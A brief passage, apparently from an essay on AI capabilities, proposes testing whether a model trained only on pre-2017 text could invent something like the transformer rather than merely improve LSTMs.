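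Researchers could test for that ability with a version of Hassabis's 1911 experiment. They could train a model only on text from before June 2017, give it the chips of that time, and ask it to improve machine translation. A model that could only tinker would probably produce a better LSTM. If the model produced something like the transformer instead, Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch would be much harder to defend.
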